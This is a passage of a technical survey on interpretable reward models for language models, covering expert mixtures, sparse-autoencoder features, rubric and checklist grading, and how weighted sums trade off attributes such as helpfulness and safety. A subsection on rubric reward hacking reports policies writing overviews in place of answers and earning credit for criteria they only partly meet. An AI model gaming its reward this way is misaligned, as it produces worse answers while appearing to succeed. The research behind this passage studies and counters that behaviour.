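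Within the model trained the new way, the three rankings give similar results on removal flips, and ranking by score gap gives a slightly higher expert advantage than ranking by contribution. The clearest gain from ranking by contribution is in expert accuracy. These tests didn't measure fidelity, so they don't show how much the ranking itself improves the descriptions. However, Wang and colleagues report that ranking by score gap alone gave repetitive descriptions, because it ignores how much the gate uses the expert.

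The main pattern held with a different backbone, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model. CoCo's fidelity was 0.34 against 0.21 for the sparse mixture, and its agreement was 94% against 70%. The sparse mixture had slightly more removal flips, 9.7% against CoCo's 7.9%.

### SARM: a reward built from thousands of features

A mixture learns its experts from preference data. The two rival methods start with a sparse autoencoder, which learns features from text without knowing which answers people prefer. It takes a list of numbers $h$ from inside a language model and converts it into a much longer list $z$, most of which is zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original list:

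$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training fits the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ by minimising the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because only a few features can describe any one text, each tends to stand for something fairly specific, though not necessarily something a person would recognise.

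Researchers had reason to try this on reward models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses autoencoders to find the features that raise or lower the reward of a 7-billion-parameter model. It includes a "jailbreak" answer that its authors wrote by hand after looking at those features.

SARM, the Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model, makes the features part of the reward itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained an autoencoder on 50 million pieces of web text, using numbers from the middle layer of a Llama model. (This is a different Zhang from SMORM's.) For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features and keeps 192 of them active. The researchers then discarded the layers above the middle, froze the encoder, and trained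 the lower layers and one weight per feature on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

Suppose only two features are active in an answer, one for worked calculations at 3.0 and one for insults at 1.0, with weights of 0.8 and −0.9. The reward is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, and without the insult it would be 2.4. The activations depend on both the prompt and the answer, but the weights never change, unlike the weights a mixture's gate produces.

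Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to name the features from texts that activate them. The weights in their examples have sensible signs, negative for a feature about harmful advice and positive for one about calculations and programming. The names fit less well. One of the three sample texts for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer further questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive" recommends living frugally and using aliases. The researchers report no overall measure of how well the names fit, and they acknowledge that some features may have no clear meaning.

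In SARM's own tests, the version built from the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An 8-billion-parameter single-score model from Skywork, whose developers had assembled the training comparisons, scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered its score to 68.4, so the features learned from web text helped.

Zhang and colleagues also edited a preference directly, multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. One feature can therefore control a limited part of the reward, but they don't report whether the edited model chose the safe answer more often.

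*SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar reward model. Wang and colleagues found that its features mostly captured punctuation, formatting and particular kinds of words, probably because its autoencoder was trained on individual tokens. SARM's autoencoder was trained on the last token of each sentence, and its features more often described whole answers.

### WIMHF: describing the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method designed to show what a preference dataset contains before anyone trains on it. The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers with a standard text-embedding model, subtracts one list from the other, and trains an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of them active for any pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the quality the feature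 represents, and a negative value means that the second does.

A language model describes each feature from five pairs, and a second model checks the description on 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues keep only the descriptions that pass a significance test, about 20 of the 32 on average. They then estimate how much each quality changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

In LMArena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two datasets would receive conflicting signals about refusals.

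Movva and colleagues used the LMArena finding to repair the data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained an ordinary single-score reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores stayed about the same. Few results for interpretable reward models show such a direct practical benefit, although the reward model was not the interpretable part here.

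The features also matched people's own explanations. In the Community Alignment dataset, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of a pair's active features, while 33% matched one of four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

A feature's effect can still mislead. In the same dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. They probably rejected these answers because the mentions were irrelevant to the questions, such as a request for formal outfits. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

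Across five of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, WIMHF's features captured an average of about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on Anthropic's data. On Reddit, the features ranked a randomly drawn chosen example above a randomly drawn rejected one 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the reward model.

### How fair the comparison is

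WIMHF did poorly on preference-700K because it wasn't designed for the task. Movva and colleagues remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Preference-700K contains many such questions. Wang and colleagues also averaged the results over all 32 features, including those whose descriptions would have failed WIMHF's own significance test. Movva and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.33 across their datasets, against 0.20 to 0.23 in the CoCo comparison, though the two papers calculate fidelity differently.

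The accuracy comparison also put SARM at a disadvantage. CoCo and the sparse mixture use a frozen backbone that is already a trained reward model, while SARM starts from an ordinary language model and has to learn preferences from the comparisons. The nine-point gap in accuracy on preference-700K therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using sparse features.

Removal flips are hard to compare across the methods because they depend on how many parts contribute to each decision. WIMHF has about four active features per pair and the most flips in the main comparison. SARM spreads each score over more than a hundred features, so removing one rarely changes the winner, whether or not that feature's description is accurate.

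A developer can refit the feature weights for each user, although Wang and colleagues count fixed weights as a drawback of both autoencoder methods. Movva and colleagues refitted the weight of one WIMHF feature, the use of paragraphs instead of lists. Annotators in Community Alignment prefer lists overall, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. Refitting that weight on 16 conversations from an annotator improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by about one point. The gain is small, but a developer can limit the adjustment to formatting and leave the weights on political or safety-related features unchanged.

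## Rubrics: stating the criteria in words instead of learning them as heads

CoCo starts with trained experts and then tries to describe what each one rewards. A developer can instead start by writing a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, such as "gives the correct dose". A language model called the grader checks an answer against each criterion, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward.

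### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this method at OpenAI for a chatbot's handling of unsafe requests. Human comparisons of answers had reflected the company's detailed rules poorly. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

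The researchers split the rules into yes/no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. The grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The reward adds these probabilities to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To fit the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The fitting penalised any pair in which the better answer didn't score at least one point higher than the worse one. The fitting took minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

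Members of the team then judged the trained policies without knowing which was which. F1 combines the first two columns:

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human comparisons about safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small here. It was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where Llama Guard 2, an outside safety classifier, rated 95% of the rule-based policy's answers safe, compared with 86% of the helpfulness-only policy's. But the total reward still includes a single learned score for helpfulness, which nobody can break down.

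### A separate rubric for each prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the learned reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. Working from reference answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini wrote those for a similar number of science questions. The models wrote seven or eight criteria per question on average and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers converted these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

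GPT-4o-mini then graded the answers. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Here are three criteria from its rubric, with four invented answers:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
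|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mentions that the base deficit is a sign of severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The policy trains with GRPO. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354, so A gets an advantage of 1.41, D gets −1.41, and B and C get zero. Training treats B, which has the correct dose but no explanation, the same as C, which has a wrong dose and a good explanation. If the criteria had equal weights, C would score 0.67 and B only 0.33. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France with a heading and a friendly closing beats the right answer without them.

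A developer can find this fault by reading the rubric and fix it by raising one weight above 1.0. As with ArmoRM, the difference between two rewards is exactly the sum of one part per criterion. A rubric also avoids scoring a poem for code readability, because its criteria are specific to the prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

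| What the grader had when it scored training answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by o3-mini from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. HealthBench uses rubrics for grading, so it may favour policies trained with them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric-trained policy scored 7% higher in relative terms than the policy trained on plain ratings. None of these experiments includes a learned reward model.

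### Checklists against learned reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, with ArmoRM as one of the reward models. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write checklists for 130,000 user requests. The model read several answers of varying quality to each request, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

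The same Qwen model graded two answers to each request, scoring every item 25 times and averaging the scores. For items that code can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word, a short program supplied half the score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these with direct preference optimisation, which learns from chosen and rejected answers without scoring new ones. For the other policies, a reward model or the same grader without a checklist picked the better answer:

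| Test | Before training | Skywork (27B) | ArmoRM (8B) | Grader without checklist | Grader with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed requests) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
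| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists did best on the three instruction-following tests, which measure much the same thing as a checklist does. The single-score Skywork model did better than checklists on the two tests of general helpfulness, and ArmoRM also did better on AlpacaEval. The clearest result is that giving the same grader a checklist improved results on all five tests.

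Checklist scores were also worse than ArmoRM at picking the better answer on RewardBench, averaging about 83 against 90. Most of the gap came from the Safety category, which the checklists weren't designed to cover.

### Graders that choose their own criteria

Some generative reward models write the criteria and the judgement in a single response. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek's model is instructed to state criteria that suit the query, give their weights, analyse the answers and then score them from 1 to 10.

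The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related practice at the same laboratory. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers to open-ended questions several times, and its combined votes were used as feedback to train it. Taking the majority of six votes raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6. Nvidia used a generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano a year later, which suggests that the approach spread.

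As with Nvidia's written critiques, the score may not follow from the reasons given. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a grader to match the median verdict of several stronger models on each criterion. The training checks the verdicts and the values extracted from the answer, but not the reasoning the grader writes before them.

### Whether the stated weights are the ones that act

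A criterion's influence depends on its weight and on how far apart the grader scores answers that meet it and answers that don't. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the criterion's gain $\Delta_k$, so a criterion with weight $w_k$ has influence $w_k\Delta_k$. If a clear-cut criterion and a vague one have equal weights but gains of 20 and 5 points, the clear-cut one counts four times as much.

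Fan and colleagues measured an average gain of 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, when the score was the grader's confidence in "yes" over "no". The gains still differed after scores were converted to yes or no verdicts, because the grader makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse. Even with scores calibrated on the true labels, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their noise. A criterion that the grader can barely judge may deserve less influence than its author intended.

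Attribute heads have the same problem, so CoCo multiplies each expert's weight by its score gap. But a rubric's weights at least show how much its author wanted each criterion to count, while ArmoRM's gate learns the weights that best predict raters' choices.

A rubric's author can also choose poor weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares experts' weights with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was 0.195, and in 10 of 48 rubrics it was negative. But weights may not matter much in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, their policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% when the labels were included.

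In that test, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but the grader may ignore the rubric's weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests how graders handle trade-offs that a rubric leaves open. The instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Six graders handled all the clear cases correctly, but in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a grader picked the same winner again after the answers swapped places, that answer met more criteria. In effect, the grader had weighted the criteria equally without any instruction in the rubric to do so.

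### Whether the grader applies the criterion as written

Small graders can get even simple yes/no statements wrong. In Mu and colleagues' tests, accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

Newer models still differ from people on graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three inexpensive language models written versions of HelpSteer2's criteria. The models matched the human rating exactly 39%, 47% and 55% of the time, while a predictor that ignored the answers matched it 60% of the time. On most of the datasets with graded scales, the models gave lower scores than the raters did, perhaps because raters follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. A head trained on the ratings can learn those conventions, which helps if the aim is to predict people's ratings.

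Agreement among graders doesn't show that they are right. On HelpSteer2, the graders' average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels increased graders' agreement with one another but not with people.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are in the same request. ArmoRM's heads don't affect one another in this way. Grading each criterion in a separate request avoids the problem for rubrics, but takes more compute.

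### What each answer costs

ArmoRM gets all 19 scores from one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model. Viswanathan and colleagues' grading took 92 hours on eight H100 graphics cards, or about ten seconds of one card's time per answer. Taking 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

Grading a small training run with a commercial model can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step run in which grading cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. Larger runs cost more, as does more careful grading. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares pairs of answers on each criterion separately, which takes 112 requests per group of answers and averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks. Judging all the criteria in one request per pair took 28 requests and averaged 62.2. Two methods that score each answer alone took 8 requests and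 averaged 56.1 and 57.4.

Classifiers could narrow the gap between written rubrics and learned heads. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two that read written criteria and return probabilities instead of text. The language models they were compared with cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Such a classifier resembles a set of heads, but a developer can change its criteria by editing a sentence.

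Unlike a new rubric criterion, a new head needs thousands of new ratings, an expense not included in the price per answer. Developers can also store a rubric and reuse it for every answer to the same prompt, as *OpenRubrics* (2025) points out.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Written criteria don't prevent reward hacking. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

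Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three frontier models on a panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

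The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or covered a related topic without making the exact claim. The proportions hardly changed between graders or during training. The mistakes can be sorted this way because rubric grading produces a verdict and a stated reason for every criterion, while an attribute head produces only a number.

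A better grader can't make up for a poor rubric, though. When the panel used the rubrics to judge a policy trained with the strong grader on medical questions, it preferred that policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training had raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85 and their conciseness by 2.91.

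Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics rewarded adding material. Criteria met by including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those requiring accuracy or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. The evidence is correlational, and frontier models made all the judgements. But the pattern makes sense, since it's easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

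*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this imbalance by raising the weights of criteria that forbid something. Suppose every criterion has a weight of 1, and an extra paragraph covers three required topics but contains a false statement. The paragraph raises the score by two points, three gained minus one lost. If the criterion against false statements has a weight of 4, the paragraph lowers the score by one point.

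Other replies target different faults. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests whether a grader still gives credit after the required evidence is removed from an answer, which could expose the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so that a policy can't keep optimising against the same list, but this can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers during training to add new criteria, because a policy may develop faults that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

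## What the designs share, and what a weighted sum cannot represent

Rubrics, attribute heads and learned experts mostly end in the same step. Each part scores the answer, and the total is a weighted sum of those scores:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score that part $k$ gives to answer $y$, and $g_k$ is the weight on that score, which is either constant or set by a gate. The designs differ in where the parts come from and in how much evidence supports people's interpretations of them. In the table, fidelity is the correlation that measures how well descriptions match the experts.

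| System | Where the parts come from | What the gate reads | What a person can inspect | Evidence for that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings of five attributes | No gate | Five scores and fixed weights | Raters agree well on helpfulness and correctness, less on the rest |
| ArmoRM | Human and GPT-4 ratings of 19 attributes | Prompt | Scores, weights and contributions | No published test of all 19 heads |
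| DMoERM | Ernie Bot's comparisons on named qualities | Input, to choose a task | A score per quality, but no weights | Experts match Ernie Bot's roleplay labels 80% to 86% of the time |
| QRM | The same kinds of ratings as ArmoRM | Prompt | A range for each score, and weights | No test of whether the ranges match people's disagreements |
| PrefMoE | Comparisons of movement | The clip itself | Weights on unnamed experts | The developers' impression of two experts |
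| SMORM | Ratings and comparisons together | Prompt, in the version with a gate | Attribute scores beside an overall score | Correctness head detects errors; verbosity head seems reversed |
| MiCRo | Comparisons | Prompt, later with a stated preference | Weights on unnamed heads | Labelled tests show mostly one contrast |
| Sparse mixture | Comparisons | Prompt | Descriptions of each expert's prompts | Fidelity 0.38; experts 15 points better on their own prompts |
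| CoCo | Comparisons | Prompt | Descriptions of what each expert favours | Fidelity 0.36; removing an expert changes 1.3% of choices |
| SARM | Features learned from web text | No gate | Active features and fixed weights | Fidelity 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Rubrics | Criteria written by people or models | No gate | Criteria, verdicts and weights | Stronger models rejected 15% to 75% of newly credited criteria |

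DMoERM doesn't fit the formula because it merges its experts before they produce scores. PrefMoE keeps the sum, but its weights depend on the clip. The other designs have some limits that come from the formula itself, so making the parts more accurate wouldn't remove them.

### Balanced answers that no weights select

Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for helpfulness and safety. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never ranks first, though many developers would want it. If it scored 0.55 on both attributes, it would rank first for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

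The balanced answer is Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative improves one score without lowering another. *ParetoHqD* (2025) notes more generally that only the extremes can have the highest weighted sum when the best available trade-offs curve inwards.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies if each policy always makes the same choice, but can reach all of them if policies may randomise. In the example, a policy that flips a coin between the two extreme answers averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both attributes. But each user gets only one answer, and half of users get one that scores 0 for safety. The theorem concerns averages, so it gives little reassurance where a single bad answer does harm. Best-of-n sampling picks individual answers, so the limit on weighted sums still applies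 to it in full.

Weights also give poor control over such a policy. With equal weights, the two extremes and every mixture of them score the same. With any other weights, one extreme scores highest, although the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the switch between extremes less abrupt.

Other ways of combining scores do select the balanced answer. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of averages with an adjustable exponent:

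$$R=\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p\le 1$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each score falls short of the best achievable, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. They prove that changing its weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, random or not. With equal weights, the rules give:

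| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, p = 1 | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.45** |
| Geometric mean, p approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.45** |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | **0.45** |
| Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.275** |

However, the training algorithms in both papers apply these rules to a policy's average scores, and the coin flip's averages of (0.5, 0.5) beat the balanced answer under every rule in the table. To favour the balanced answer, a developer has to combine each answer's scores before averaging across answers.

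These rules also need scores with a meaningful zero. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out an advantage of the geometric mean, which is that multiplying one attribute's scores by ten doesn't change any rankings. Adding a constant to those scores can, however. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so Xiong and Singh assume a baseline policy whose average score is a known constant. Heads fitted to ratings, like ArmoRM's, suit these rules better. Taking the lowest of ArmoRM's 19 scores would still be a mistake, since a short, correct answer could fail because it isn't verbose.

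The choice of rule is mostly a question of values. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as ways to combine several parties' rewards, and finds that the theoretical error shrinks at the same rate with more data under all three. MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum to groups of people to protect the worst-off group. A developer who gives up the weighted sum can no longer split the difference between two totals exactly into one part per attribute.

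Another remedy keeps the weighted sum but changes its weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that this gives better results than fixed weights, in fewer training steps. The gain may be small when attributes rarely conflict, as Yuan and colleagues found with three of ArmoRM's heads.

### A weight is not an influence

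The weights in a sum set how many points on one attribute make up for a point lost on another. They don't show how often each attribute decides the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) makes this argument about the indices that rank countries by competitiveness or quality of government, where people take the published weights as measures of importance.

Suppose two unrelated heads have equal weights, but one head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other's 0.02. The first head moves the total ten times as much. *Ratings and rankings* proposes measuring importance by the correlation ratio, the share of the total's variance that one variable explains. In this example, the first head's share is 99%. HelpSteer2's coherence ratings cluster near the maximum, so a head that predicts them can do little to separate two answers, even with a large weight.

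The same problem affects training with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when a policy trains on a plain sum of rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the training signal is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the total's, and $X_i$ adds up its covariances with the other rewards. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.0995.

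Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability in Japanese. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time. The researchers also tried dividing each reward's deviation from the group average by that reward's own standard deviation before adding the results. With this change, GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time, and both rewards ended slightly above their starting values.

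Even when rewards are normalised to have equal influence, changing their weights can have little effect if one is much easier to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Nvidia to solve mathematics problems, with a bonus for answers under 4,000 tokens. They normalised the rewards separately, much as Ichihara and colleagues did, but cutting the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. Adding a condition worked better, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. When only correct answers could earn the bonus, accuracy on problems from the AIME competition was 57.7%, compared with 53.1% without the condition and 55.4% before training. However, the condition also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

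Normalising can also do harm by magnifying noise, as it did with rubric criteria in Fan and colleagues' tests. Someone who only wants to inspect a finished reward model can more simply multiply each weight by the score gap between two particular answers, as contribution contrast does.

### Attributes that move together

When two attributes nearly always agree, the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose two heads vary equally and correlate at 0.943, like HelpSteer2's ratings for helpfulness and correctness. One developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and correctness 0.1, and another does the reverse. Their total scores correlate at 0.96, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the two weightings rank only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs of responses differently. Both weightings could fit noisy human choices about equally well, even though they imply opposite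 priorities.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which different sets of rewards can fit the same preferences. Replacing one set with another changes which weights express a given trade-off. The paper proves that policies trained on the learned rewards are Pareto optimal for the true ones if the weights stay within a certain range. Outside that range, the guarantee for three objectives is only approximate. A policy can therefore meet this standard even if its weights can't be read directly as the trade-off between the true rewards.

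Normalising doesn't remove the problem. If a developer adds a safety head unrelated to the helpfulness and correctness heads, and scales all three to vary equally, a second theorem of Ichihara and colleagues implies that the training signal correlates at 0.88 with helpfulness and with correctness, but at only 0.45 with safety. Two near-duplicate heads give the quality they share about twice the influence of a quality with one head. ArmoRM has several heads for general helpfulness and one for safety, so normalising its heads and weighting them equally would favour helpfulness.

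Developers can try to make the heads or experts less correlated during training. ArmoRM's verbosity correction and ODIN's separate length head each remove one correlation, while the sparse mixture penalises correlation between all its experts, which slightly lowers accuracy. Decorrelating attributes can also change what their scores measure. For example, a correctness score stripped of everything it shares with helpfulness may no longer measure correctness.

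An easier remedy is for a developer to add up the weights of heads whose scores rise and fall together, and report only the sum as informative. ArmoRM's gate is quick to retrain, so a developer could also retrain it on different samples of comparisons and see which weights stay roughly the same.

### An unsafe answer to a harmless prompt

Most of the gates in the table read only the prompt, so the weights can't respond to anything in the answer.

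Suppose someone asks how to make garlic oil. Answer A gives a clear recipe but recommends keeping the oil at room temperature for weeks, which can cause botulism. Answer B is a little less polished and recommends the fridge. The prompt looks harmless, so the gate gives safety a weight of only 0.05:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.860 |
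| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.760 + 0.045 = 0.805 |

The safety head has detected the danger, but A still wins. B would need a safety weight above 0.11.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the weight on safety with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers first marked whether each answer was safe in all of 14 categories, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness separately. A reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that unsafe answers should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The policy then trains on this problem:

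$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The algorithm trains the policy to raise $R-\lambda C$, increasing $\lambda$ while the average $C$ is too high and reducing it once the policy meets the limit. The policy therefore still trains on a weighted sum, and Safe RLHF still has the problem with balanced answers. But the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training finds the weight. Training doesn't lower $\lambda$ for prompts that look harmless.

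Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers harmful before the three rounds of training and 2.45% afterward. They also rated the final model much more helpful. Each round used new data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke bad answers, so these figures reflect the effect of the whole procedure, not just the constraint.

A comparison with seven fixed values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the constraint. With GPT-4 as judge, very high and very low values improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive method. A finer search might have found a fixed value that did as well. Raters also agreed more often when asked about the two qualities separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when they gave one overall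 preference.

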